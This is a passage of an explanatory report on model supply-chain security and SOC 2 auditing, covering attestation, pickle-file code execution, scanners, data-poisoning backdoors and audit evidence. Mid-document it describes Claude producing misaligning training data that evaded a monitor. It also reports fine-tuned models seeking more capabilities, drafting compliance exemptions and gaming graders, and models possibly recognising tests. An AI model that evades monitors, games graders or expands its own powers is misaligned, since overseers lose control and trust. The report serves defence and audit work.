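1. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it. The hardware combines each digest d with the value M already in a protected register, M′ = H(M ‖ d). Programs can't set this register directly, so its final value depends on everything that started and in what order. This is called measured boot.
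2. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. The hardware signs a report with the register's value and that number, using a key that the chip maker vouches for.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the measurements with the values it expects.
5. If everything matches, a key service sends the machine the key that decrypts the weights.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report from when the machine still passed the check. Because the key is released only to machines that pass, a machine that fails has only encrypted weights and can't run the model.

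NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes how to verify a protected virtual machine with a GPU before releasing the key to a model's encrypted weights. The model's owner builds and signs the machine's software image, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. Another company operates the hardware. The verifier examines reports from the processor and the GPU together and rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and an unapproved GPU state. The virtual machine accepts requests only after it has received the key and loaded the weights into protected memory.

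A customer of a hosted model could act as the verifier by checking the report before sending any data. The provider would have to offer such reports and publish the expected measurements, ideally with source code so that outsiders can work out what software the measurements represent. The measured software would also have to check the weights' digest, because the boot measurement doesn't cover the 140 GB of weights on a separate disk.

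In the simpler scheme in Sharif's draft, the provider signs each answer together with a record of the model that produced it. Tillbrook could later prove what the provider had stated. But a provider that secretly used a cheaper model could just as easily sign a false record.

### A provider's weights on a customer's machines

A bank may want to run a closed model on its own servers so that its records never leave them. The model's provider then worries that the bank or an intruder will copy the weights. Imran Siddique's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation, September 2026) describes a proposed format for this case, the Weight Custody Manifest.

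The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the approved serving software. The model's builder and a custodian that runs the key service both sign it. The bank's server requests the model key, receives a single-use challenge and responds with a hardware report. The report includes a temporary public key from that server, which the custodian uses to encrypt the model key so that only that server can decrypt it. Someone who forwards another machine's valid report therefore can't decrypt the model key.

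The server also has to renew its permission at fixed intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop answering and erase the key. This lets the provider withdraw a serving program that turns out to have a flaw, but the bank's agent also stops if the renewal service is down for too long. Before signing a contract, the bank should ask how long the agent can keep running during such an outage.

The central decision in the design is whether to release a key. In Siddique's example, the key service released a key for the approved measurement and refused to release one for a changed measurement, with the reason `measurement not in accepted_measurements`. The example used made-up reports and a placeholder key, so it tested the logic but not the hardware. The reference software also passed 91 tests supplied by its developers. The format has not reached version 1.0, and the bank would be an early adopter.

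### What must still be trusted

A matching measurement, like a matching digest, doesn't show that the software is safe. Siddique's example is an approved program that passes every check even though it contains a function that exports the weights. Somebody has to review the software before adding its measurement to the list of approved measurements, and that list needs the same protection as Tillbrook's list of allowed signers.

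Everyone involved also has to trust the chip makers and their signing keys. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers, using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. With the keys they could forge reports, including ones that made unprotected NVIDIA GPUs look protected. Intel and AMD say their hardware is not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

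Physical access is therefore the weak point, and the company that owns the machine always has it. A provider that hosts its own model has a reputation to lose and little reason to open its servers to forge a report. With a Weight Custody Manifest, the machine belongs to the customer, whom the provider wants to keep from copying the weights. The provider should combine the hardware check with a contract and limit such deployments to customers it would trust with physical access to the servers.

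## Malicious content in files that pass the check

CC6.8 covers both unauthorized and malicious software. Comparing a file's digest with the approved one addresses only the unauthorized software, because Tillbrook may have approved a harmful file by mistake. A model file can contain code that runs when a server loads it. Somebody may also have trained a harmful behavior into the weights, which is much harder to find than such code.

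### How a pickle file runs code

Python, the language of most AI software, has a built-in format called pickle for saving the objects a program is working with. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the loading program carries them out in order. For a table of weights, they amount to:

1. Import the function that rebuilds tables.
2. Look up the table's shape and the location of its numbers.
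3. Call the function with these values.
4. Store the result under the table's name.

Whoever writes the file chooses the function in step 1, which can be almost any function on the machine, including one that runs operating system commands. Loading the file can therefore run an attacker's code with the server's permissions before anyone uses the model.

The safetensors format, which Tillbrook's weights use, has no such instructions. A file starts with a header that lists each table, followed by the numbers themselves. An entry in the header looks like this:

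```
"layers.0.attention.weight": {
  "dtype": "BF16",
  "shape": [8192, 8192],
  "data_offsets": [0, 134217728]
}
```

In a safetensors file, each table of numbers has an entry that gives the type of number, the size of the table and the position of its first and last bytes. The loader copies those bytes into memory. The format has no way to import or call a function, so an attacker can't add code that the loader would run. A bug in the loader could still let a malformed file do damage. Developers can fix such a bug, but pickle's ability to call functions is part of its design.

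Many publishers still use pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The publishers of those 929 repositories included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and users downloaded the most popular of these models 7.2 million times a month. *PickleBall* (2025) found that monthly downloads of pickle models were rising even though safer formats were available.

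### What scanners find and miss

Malicious models appear to be rare. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites one scan that found 91 among about 760,000 models, or roughly one in 8,000, and another that found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. Both counts exclude any malicious models the scans missed.

A scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. Most scanners classify the file by the names of the functions it imports. ModelScan mainly checks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Fickling has a list of safe functions and flags any others. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two methods. Qin and colleagues compared these three scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

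| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner couldn't read, so they overstate how well ModelScan performed. It passed seven of the 92 malicious files as safe, and the reported rates imply that it gave no result for another nine, so it caught 76. Tillbrook should treat any file its scanner can't read as having failed the scan.

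DITTO also traces how the file uses each suspicious function and asks a language model whether that use is normal. It takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the others. DITTO made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 malicious files, all of them demonstrations that did no real damage. The same researchers built DITTO and the test collection, so DITTO may do worse on files that others collect.

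False alarms are also a practical problem, because engineers who repeatedly investigate them will probably start ignoring warnings. Hugging Face had labeled 21 of the files in the researchers' survey "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in any of them. Most were image-recognition models that use an ordinary Python function which attackers also use.

PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, can instead load pickle files in a restricted mode that refuses any function outside a short list. This is safer than a scan because unlisted functions never run, but some legitimate models fail to load. The loader from the *PickleBall* study, which also restricts functions, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models.

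Tillbrook can avoid most of this by accepting only safetensors. If it needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, it can convert the file in a container that has no network access and no passwords, keep the converted file and delete the container. Converting the file requires loading it, so any malicious code in it will run in the container. The code can't reach Tillbrook's systems from there, but it could still alter the weights during the conversion.

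### Code next to the weights

Safetensors protects only the weight files, and the chat template in the same folder is still a program. The altered templates that Fogel and colleagues tested passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. A template is short enough for a developer to read in full. Tillbrook should compare it with the publisher's original whenever someone else has repackaged the model.

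Some models also come with Python files, usually because the standard software doesn't support the model's structure. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, executes these files only if the operator sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Setting it gives the publisher's code the same access that a malicious pickle file would have, even if all the weights are in safetensors.

Tillbrook should leave the option off if the model works without it. Otherwise, a developer should review the Python files as they would the company's own code and add them to the manifest, so that the server runs the reviewed copy rather than a version the publisher uploaded later.

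### A few hundred poisoned documents

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An attacker can create one by data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data that connect the trigger with the behavior. Training on these examples builds the behavior into the weights, which contain no code for a scanner to find.

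In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had previously described these attacks by the share of the data an attacker has to control, which suggested that large models would be hard to poison, since even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish.

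With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents worked almost equally well on the largest and smallest models, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

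The team also tested fine-tuning by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, and more complex behaviors may require more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

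Tillbrook can't inspect the data behind its base model, so it depends on the publisher's care. It trained the adapter itself on old support conversations, and customers wrote one side of each. But a customer who repeats a strange phrase in 250 chats controls only the questions, while the poisoned examples in the fine-tuning study also contained the wrong answers. An employee or data supplier who can edit the answers is therefore a greater risk than a customer. Tillbrook should limit who can change the training set and record the set's digest.

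### Training data that passes inspection

A company can catch careless contamination by screening its training data before using it, but recent experiments suggest that screening is weak against a capable attacker.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) describes a test that Anthropic ran on its own defenses. The researchers had Claude write training data to make a small experimental model misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practice against that monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded.

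Voss (2026), in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, reports that every run succeeded and that Claude produced nine such datasets. The effect appeared in both models the researchers fine-tuned, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Some of the fine-tuned models tried to expand their own capabilities or drafted exemptions from compliance rules.

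Anthropic calls the test deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of its defenses. Tillbrook shouldn't rely on a downloaded filter alone, because attackers can practice against a public monitor, which most can't do with a company's private one.

Screening can also fail because the effect of an example depends on the other training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the small open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on different mixtures of these lists and clean ones, which the original model had written for other users.

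| Training data | German answers to Michael | German answers to others |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72% | 0% |

Adding clean data created the backdoor, although clean data would normally be expected to weaken a poison. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not create it. According to the researchers, every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the name, so the model can't learn from these examples which of the two goes with German. Training then tends to connect German with the task, and the effect doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German influence, so training on them as well connects German with the name instead.

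They express this in a simple formula for the share L of the behavior that the model shows when it sees the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to connect the behavior with the task and with the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the effect, so the closeness to the measured 72% is weak evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behavior from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

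The effect isn't limited to German. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that asked it to. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, 15.7% were misaligned under that prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary one. Clarke and colleagues worked mostly with two small models and with data built for the purpose, so nobody knows yet how often this happens by accident.

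Removing the bad examples may not help either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that a model trained on records of a misbehaving agent leaked information in 24.9% of tests. The rate was 24.6% when the researchers deleted every harmful action from the records, and 15.5% when the records came from an agent that had behaved well from the start. Engels and Nanda (2026) report a similar result from Google DeepMind in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* For two unwanted behaviors, they identified small sets of prompts where deleting the examples did not remove the behavior, but having a different model write the answers did.

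The origin of training data can therefore matter as much as its content. If Tillbrook buys 20,000 model-written support conversations, a reviewer may find nothing wrong with any of them. The adapter's provenance record should still name the model that wrote them and the system prompt it was given, so that Tillbrook can trace the data if that model is later found to have a problem.

### What tests for backdoors can find

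Testing the finished model is more informative than reviewing its data, because tests measure the combined effect of that data. Tests can detect broad misbehavior, as well as a backdoor if the tester has some idea of the trigger. In the grading experiment, a prompt that resembled the original one brought out some of the misalignment, with 9.5% of answers misaligned compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. But Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models mostly ignored phrases similar to the trigger, so testing with a similar phrase often won't reveal a backdoor.

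No current method can certify that a model has no backdoor. Trying every possible trigger is impractical because three words from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10¹⁵ phrases, which would take more than thirty years to test at a million per second. Researchers can examine a model's internal activity, where misalignment sometimes leaves a recognizable pattern, but they need the weights and some knowledge of what to look for.

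Large developers have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as limitations that misalignment appearing only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real customers.

Ordinary limits on the agent, such as the refund tool's $50 maximum, protect Tillbrook against an unknown backdoor better than another week of searching would.

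### Whether signing gives false assurance

Some critics argue that signing can make matters worse because people relax when they see a valid signature. The SolarWinds attack is a good example. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the OMS format and also sells a model scanner, writes that the malicious code went unnoticed for months partly because it carried a valid signature.

HiddenLayer replies that a scan examines a model at one moment, while a signature confirms that the same model is in production. Without a digest, Tillbrook's test results might describe a different model from the one its customers use. This reply is convincing, but it requires Tillbrook to test the exact combination of files it deploys. Results for the original weights don't carry over to a quantized copy, and testing files separately can miss an attack split between a wrapper and its metadata.

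The objection is still right that a manager who sees "signature valid" on a screen may well read it as "safe". Tillbrook can reduce this risk by having the release system sign a manifest only after the scans and tests have passed, and by showing those results next to the signature. The signature then shows that the company tested these files and accepted the results, but not how good the tests were.

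### What to require before approval

Before it signs a manifest, Tillbrook should:

1. reject pickle files, and scan the rest of the folder
2. have a developer read the chat template and any Python files
3. record where the training data came from, including any model that wrote it
4. test the complete release, with the quantized weights, adapter, template and prompt that customers will get
5. repeat some of the tests with names, phrases and system prompts that occur in the training data
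6. store the results under the manifest's digest.

Step 5 takes little work and follows from the German experiment, where a test without the name Michael would have found nothing. If Tillbrook's training data came from several suppliers, the test should include each supplier's usual greetings and tags. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such greetings and tags before mixing the data, but haven't tested whether this works.

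The stored result could look like this:

```
manifest         7d20...
weight format    safetensors only
scan             no findings, no unread files
code review      chat template; no other code
training data    own support chats; no model-written text
tests            1,200 conversations, 0 wrongful refunds
known gaps       no data records from the base model's publisher
```

With no failures in 1,200 conversations, Tillbrook can be about 95% confident that the agent wrongly approves refunds in fewer than 0.25% (3 divided by 1,200) of similar conversations. This figure doesn't cover conversations that contain a secret trigger, because they aren't similar to those 1,200.

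The last line of the record matters because the person who approves the release should know that Tillbrook is accepting a risk that testing can't eliminate. If researchers later find a backdoor in the base model, Tillbrook can use the digests to find every release that contains the affected weights and take those releases out of service the same day.

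## What SOC 2 auditors test and why the gap remains

Tillbrook now has a signed manifest, a check that runs whenever the agent starts, and test results for each release. An accountant who examines these controls tests whether they worked throughout the examination period as Tillbrook described them, so the findings depend heavily on Tillbrook's wording. The accountant doesn't judge whether the agent is good at its job or whether its weights contain a backdoor.

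In this example, Tillbrook again runs the open-weight model on its own servers, and its Type 2 report covers June 1 to November 30, 2026.

### A control that can fail

A weak control might read "Tillbrook uses cryptographic signing to protect its AI models." A single signature file would show that this is true, even if no server ever verified it. Tillbrook's version is more specific:

```
Before any copy of the support agent starts in production, an
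automated check compares its files with the signed manifest of the
current release. The agent does not start if a file differs, is
missing or is not listed. Security staff record the cause of every
refused start within one business day.
```

The accountant can look for a start without a comparison, a start that went ahead despite a mismatch, or a refused start that nobody investigated. Any of these would show that the control had failed. Tillbrook lists a second control, under which two named people approve each manifest before the release system signs it. Without that control, the check could work correctly and still let through a release nobody had approved.

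### The full list of deployments

The accountant first needs a list of every time the check should have run. That means every attempt to start a copy of the agent, not just every release, because a release can pass the check on Wednesday and an engineer can start another copy of it on Saturday without any check. Tillbrook approved 31 releases in the six months, while its servers tried to start a copy of the agent 4,870 times.

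The list of starts also has to come from somewhere other than the check's own log, because a start that skipped the check leaves no entry there. Kubernetes can record every request to create a pod, and the list can be drawn from that record. The auditor should run the query, or watch an engineer run it, and confirm the dates and the total, because an emailed spreadsheet may be missing rows.

Accounting firms often test about 25 instances of a control that runs many times a day. If two of the 4,870 starts skipped the check, a random sample of 25 would have only about a 1% chance of including either of them. If all 25 passed, the accountant could be 95% confident only that the check had failed in fewer than about 11% of starts (1 − 0.05^(1/25)). SOC 2 calls for reasonable assurance rather than certainty, so a sample like this is normal.

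For this control, though, the accountant can do much better with little effort. Both lists are computer records, so a short program can match every start with its verification record:

| Start attempts, June 1 to November 30 | Number |
|---|---|
| Check passed, agent started | 4,861 |
| Check failed, start refused | 7 |
| No verification record | 2 |
| Total | 4,870 |

### The evidence for each sampled release

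Approvals involve human judgment, so the accountant still has to read some of them. They might pick eight of the 31 releases at random and trace each one from its approval to a server.

| Evidence | What the accountant compares | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The names and time with the list of people allowed to approve | An approval after the release went live |
| Manifest | The listed files with the parts of the agent | No entry for the adapter or the prompt |
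| Verification log | The digest in the log with the approved one | A different digest, or files the check ignored |
| Refused start | The alert with the ticket that explains it | An agent that started anyway, or no ticket |

For the release of November 18, the records would look like this:

```
approval   release manager; head of support     Nov 18  10:12
manifest   7d20..., signed by release account   Nov 18  10:15
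start      copy 14 of the agent                 Nov 18  11:03
expected   7d20...
found      43 of 43 files match, no extra files
mode       block
result     started
```

The order of the times matters because an approval at 11:30 would mean that the agent had been running for almost half an hour without one. The "mode" line also matters because, if it read "warn", the agent would have started regardless of what the check found.

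The accountant can also confirm one comparison independently by asking an engineer to compute the digest of a file on a running server. The adapter is a good choice because it strongly affects the agent and is small, so the engineer doesn't need to hash all 140 GB.

Thousands of successful starts don't show that the check can block anything, because a faulty program that always reported a match would produce the same log. The accountant therefore needs to see a refusal. Six of Tillbrook's seven were monthly tests, in which staff changed one byte on purpose, and the seventh came from a full disk that had cut a download short. The November test left this record:

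```
test       one byte changed in the adapter      Nov 24  14:20
expected   5d18f7c2
found      90ab33fe
result     start refused, alert sent            Nov 24  14:21
cause      planned monthly test                 Nov 24  15:05
```

If there had been no refused starts in the period, the accountant could ask Tillbrook to run such a test while the accountant watches.

### An exception and its effect on the opinion

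The two starts without a verification record are what accountants call exceptions, cases in which a control didn't work as described. They happened on Saturday, September 12, when an engineer dealing with a rush of customers started two extra copies of the agent in a part of the cluster where pods didn't carry the label that triggers the check.

The accountant then asks whether Tillbrook therefore failed to meet CC6.8. Tillbrook can show from its storage log that nobody changed the files that week. Another copy, started from the same folder 40 minutes later, also passed verification. The two unchecked copies were therefore almost certainly correct, and the accountant would probably give an unqualified opinion. The report would still list the exception next to the test: "2 of 4,870 starts had no verification record." Tillbrook could add a response explaining that the cluster now rejects pods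 without the label, but the accountant's opinion wouldn't cover that response.

Suppose instead that an expired certificate had stopped every copy of the agent from starting one day in August, and an engineer had switched the check to warn-only mode and forgotten about it for three weeks. About 560 copies would have started, and nobody would have read the warnings. Unless another control had done the same job, the accountant would probably give a qualified opinion, which states that the controls worked except in the area it names. If the failures had affected many criteria, the opinion could be adverse, meaning the controls as a whole didn't do what they should.

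A customer who reads only the opinion would miss the September exception. Most of the information about how well a control worked is in the tests and their results, which come near the end of a Type 2 report, often after dozens of pages of description.

### What a screenshot of the policy proves

Suppliers often give their accountant screenshots, which are quick to make. Tillbrook could send one of a settings page that reads "Model signature verification: enabled". It would show that the setting was on for one cluster at that moment. The page would look the same if the check ran in warn-only mode, ignored the chat template or skipped every pod without a label.

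A written signing policy is even weaker evidence, because it records only what management wants to happen. HITRUST, which certifies security controls, mostly in healthcare, separates these kinds of evidence in its requirement on AI downloads. The assessor looks first for a policy, then for procedures that explain how staff carry it out. To decide whether the company has implemented the requirement, the assessor examines the system itself, using a sample where possible. Two further levels cover whether the company measures how well the control works and deals with the problems it finds.

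Tillbrook's screenshot belongs somewhere between the first two levels and the third. It is acceptable for explaining the control to the accountant, but a Type 2 report needs evidence from the whole period, and the screenshot shows only one afternoon in November.

### Who says that SOC 2 has a gap

Several organizations and writers have pointed out that SOC 2 doesn't deal properly with AI, but they mean different things by it.

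The Cloud Security Alliance wrote in an August 2026 note that the AICPA had issued no criteria specific to AI and that auditors were improvising. The claim about the criteria was accurate at the time. *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, a page by the compliance vendor Bright Defense that the note cites, confirms that the AICPA still publishes the 2017 criteria with the 2022 points of focus.

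The claim that accountants improvise has weaker support. The note's sources include a Bright Defense page on proposed changes to the general rules for accountants' examinations and an article about peer reviewers, the accountants who check the work of other accounting firms. The article is real, and Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* links to it under the title "AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks". But both sources concern SOC 2 work in general, not how accountants examine AI agents. Accountants plausibly improvise, since they have no detailed guidance to follow, but this is better read as the note's judgment than as a finding.

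Security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 doesn't cover agent-specific risks, such as prompt injection (text that tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions) and unauthorized actions. Comparing file digests wouldn't close that gap, because an agent running exactly the approved files can still follow malicious instructions.

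Accounting firms describe the problem more cautiously. In the announcement for its webcast *The future of SOC reporting*, KPMG says accountants and suppliers need to understand when AI is relevant to a SOC examination. That suggests they don't all agree yet on when it is.

There is broad agreement that SOC 2 offers little on AI in general. The narrower claim, that SOC 2 reports usually leave out checks on weights and prompts, rests on the wording of the criteria and on suppliers' incentives. There appears to be no published count of how many reports include such checks, and one would be hard to produce because suppliers normally share SOC 2 reports only with customers and others who agree to keep them confidential.

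### The case that the criteria are broad enough

Some accountants would say the criteria have no gap, because CC6.8 lets a supplier use whatever controls suit its technology. The criteria don't mention Kubernetes either, yet accountants routinely examine companies that use it. If the AICPA wrote a new criterion for every new kind of file, the list would soon be long and out of date.

The flexibility also benefits smaller companies. Baker Tilly notes that the AICPA's guide accepts that a smaller, less complex company may meet the governance objectives with a simpler structure. Similarly, a startup with ten employees and one agent could use a simpler release process than a bank, as long as the process kept out unauthorized changes.

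This is a good argument against rewriting CC6.8 to mention weights and prompts by name, since Tillbrook's control fits the present criterion and an accountant can test it. But the customer's problem is that the criterion also lets a supplier leave such a control out. Two suppliers can both receive clean opinions on CC6.8 even if only one of them compares its weights with anything. The AICPA doesn't seem fully satisfied with the present wording either. Umesh reported that its vice-president, Amy Pawlicki, said the proposed changes would refine the criteria "so they can adapt to rapidly evolving technologies".

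### How a clean report can leave out the agent

Suppose one of Tillbrook's competitors buys a ready-made set of controls and gets its report in a few weeks. The part on CC6.8 might look like this:

| Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops run antivirus software | Inspected the settings of 25 laptops | No exceptions |
| Only administrators can install software on servers | Inspected the list of administrators | No exceptions |
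| A second developer reviews code changes | Inspected 25 changes | No exceptions |

Every line could be accurate even if the competitor lets support managers edit the live system prompt through a web page and lets servers load any adapter they find in storage. The accountant wouldn't have tested either practice, because no control covers the prompt or the adapter.

The gap remains mainly because suppliers write their own controls. An accountant can object that the list is too short to meet the criterion, but has to argue the case with little help from the points of focus, which are optional and don't currently mention models. The supplier chooses and pays the accountant, so an accountant who insists on an extra control may lose the client to one who doesn't.

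Price competition makes this worse. *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), an August press release from the security and compliance firm RISCPoint, argues that the market for SOC 2 reports is repeating the mistakes that destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint works in the same market and may gain from customers' distrust of cheaper reports, so its warning needs other support. Zeltser, who has written about SOC 2 reports for years, also finds that promises of "fast and easy" have damaged their credibility. The AICPA's guidance to peer reviewers suggests that it sees a problem too, though none of these sources shows how common bad reports are.

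A lack of tools for examining AI, which people also cite, seems to be a less important reason for the gap. The comparison in Tillbrook's example needs two logs, a short program and a standard command that computes a digest, and firms that examine cloud companies already do similar work. It is more likely that accountants don't know what to ask for. An accountant who has never heard of an adapter won't notice that the manifest doesn't list one. KPMG lists the examination team's competence among the AI topics that firms have to consider, which fits this explanation.

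Customers share some of the responsibility. A purchasing department that only records whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report gives that supplier no reason to pay for a better one.

### More explicit wording in other frameworks

Other organizations' requirements come much closer to the check Tillbrook runs. NIST's SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls for US federal systems, includes SI-7 on integrity and CM-14 on signed components. RAND lists controls specifically for model weights. HITRUST has a requirement for AI components that a company downloads.

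The Cloud Security Alliance publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a list of controls for companies that build or use AI. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) explains how to test those controls at companies that use other companies' AI services. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched a certification for agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists its requirements.

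| Framework | Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SI-7 | "Employ integrity verification tools to detect unauthorized changes" | Software, firmware and information that the organization names |
| NIST CM-14 | No installation "without verification that the component has been digitally signed" | Software and firmware that the organization names |
| RAND, MW.DIDV-2 | Check that weights are intact "using hashing, checksums, and digital signatures" | Weights |
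| HITRUST | Check "cryptographic hashes and/or digital signatures" before use | Downloaded models, software packages, datasets and agent tools |
| AI Controls Matrix, audit steps for AIS-04 | "Are prompts sanitized, version-controlled, and tested?" | Prompts in applications that use AI services |
| AIUC-1, as listed by CompliancePoint | Security measures "including encryption, access controls, and authorization" | The environment where a model runs |

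SI-7 avoids the argument over whether weights are software, because it also covers "information". A company that uses it has to name the items it will check and decide what to do when one has changed. Optional additions to SI-7 require a check at startup and an automatic response, such as shutting the system down. Together, these come close to Tillbrook's deployment check. But the company chooses which items to check, so it could include its operating system and leave out its prompts. CM-14 is stricter about blocking but covers only software and firmware, so whether it applies to weights depends on whether they count as software.

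RAND's wording is the clearest on weights, and a companion control, MW.DIDV-1, also calls for regular verification. Neither control explains what an auditor should inspect. HITRUST gives assessors much more detail. It splits the requirement into four parts, for models, software packages, datasets and tools, and explains how to test each. It also cites the guidance the requirement draws on, including OWASP's lists of AI threats and the US National Security Agency's 2024 advice on deploying AI systems.

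The word "downloaded" limits HITRUST's requirement, though. Tillbrook trained its adapter and wrote its prompt itself, so neither counts as a download. A company could also meet the requirement by checking the base model only once, when it arrives from the publisher, even if somebody altered the stored copy six months later. When a company uses a hosted model, HITRUST lets it inherit the requirement from the provider, much as a SOC 2 report can carve out a subservice organization.

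The AI Controls Matrix covers prompts in the most detail. Under its auditing guidelines, the auditor requests prompt templates, Git logs and change tickets, which are far better evidence than a policy. For deployment, the auditor examines how the company stores and versions its prompts and whether it documents model versions. These steps would probably have revealed that a manager could edit Tillbrook's live prompt through a web console, if the auditor had asked where the agent reads its prompt from. Checking version control alone wouldn't have revealed this, because the agent no longer used the prompt in the repository. The matrix covers model security in a separate domain.

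Tillbrook can use one of these frameworks alongside SOC 2, because an accountant can examine a company against additional criteria in the same engagement, known as SOC 2+. Tillbrook could also just borrow the best parts of the frameworks' wording. Its own control already combines the startup check from SI-7, the refusal from CM-14 and the digests from RAND's list, and applies them to prompts as well.

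### AIUC-1 and the joint offering with the AICPA

AIUC-1 has attracted the most interest as a possible answer to the gap in SOC 2. According to Zeltser, the framework is presented as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". The January 2026 version has 49 controls across subjects such as security, reliability and accountability, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. An outside auditor collects evidence once a year, and AIUC runs technical tests every quarter. Its auditors include Schellman, Coalfire, BDO and Grant Thornton, according to an announcement by the accounting firm Sensiba.

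It is less clear whether AIUC-1 requires a company to compare its weights with an approved version. CompliancePoint's list for requirement B008 includes encryption, access controls and authorization for the environment where a model runs, but no digests or signatures. Open Cybersecurity, which runs an apparently unofficial site about the standard, summarizes B008 as including "model integrity verification". That summary may come from detailed guidance under the requirement or be an interpretation. A customer who cares about this should ask to see the exact wording and the evidence the auditor accepted.

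The tests focus on what an agent does. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that one of its own AI products had received the certification after more than 900 technical tests, including tests for made-up answers, unsafe content and prompt injection. These tests give customers information that a digest can't. But Tillbrook changes its prompt about once a week, so it would deploy around 13 versions between quarterly tests. To show that the results still applied to the agent customers use in the tenth week, Tillbrook would have to show what had changed since the test, and it needs the manifest and the verification logs to do that.

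Zeltser also raises doubts about how AIUC-1 works as a business. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. The supplier also picks its auditor, as with SOC 2. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's founders answer that bad certificates would cost them money, because AIUC would have to pay when an agent it certified and insured caused a loss. This incentive is real, but it works slowly and only for agents that AIUC insures.

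On October 19, 2026, the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The two organizations called it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

The AICPA would have little reason to offer this if it thought an ordinary SOC 2 report gave customers enough information about an agent. The announcement is therefore better evidence of a general gap than any vendor's complaint, even though the AICPA and AIUC have something to sell. It doesn't settle the question of weights and prompts, because suppliers still write their own controls in the SOC 2 part. If AIUC-1 doesn't require suppliers to compare digests either, a supplier could complete both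 parts without doing so.

### What the AICPA proposed in 2026

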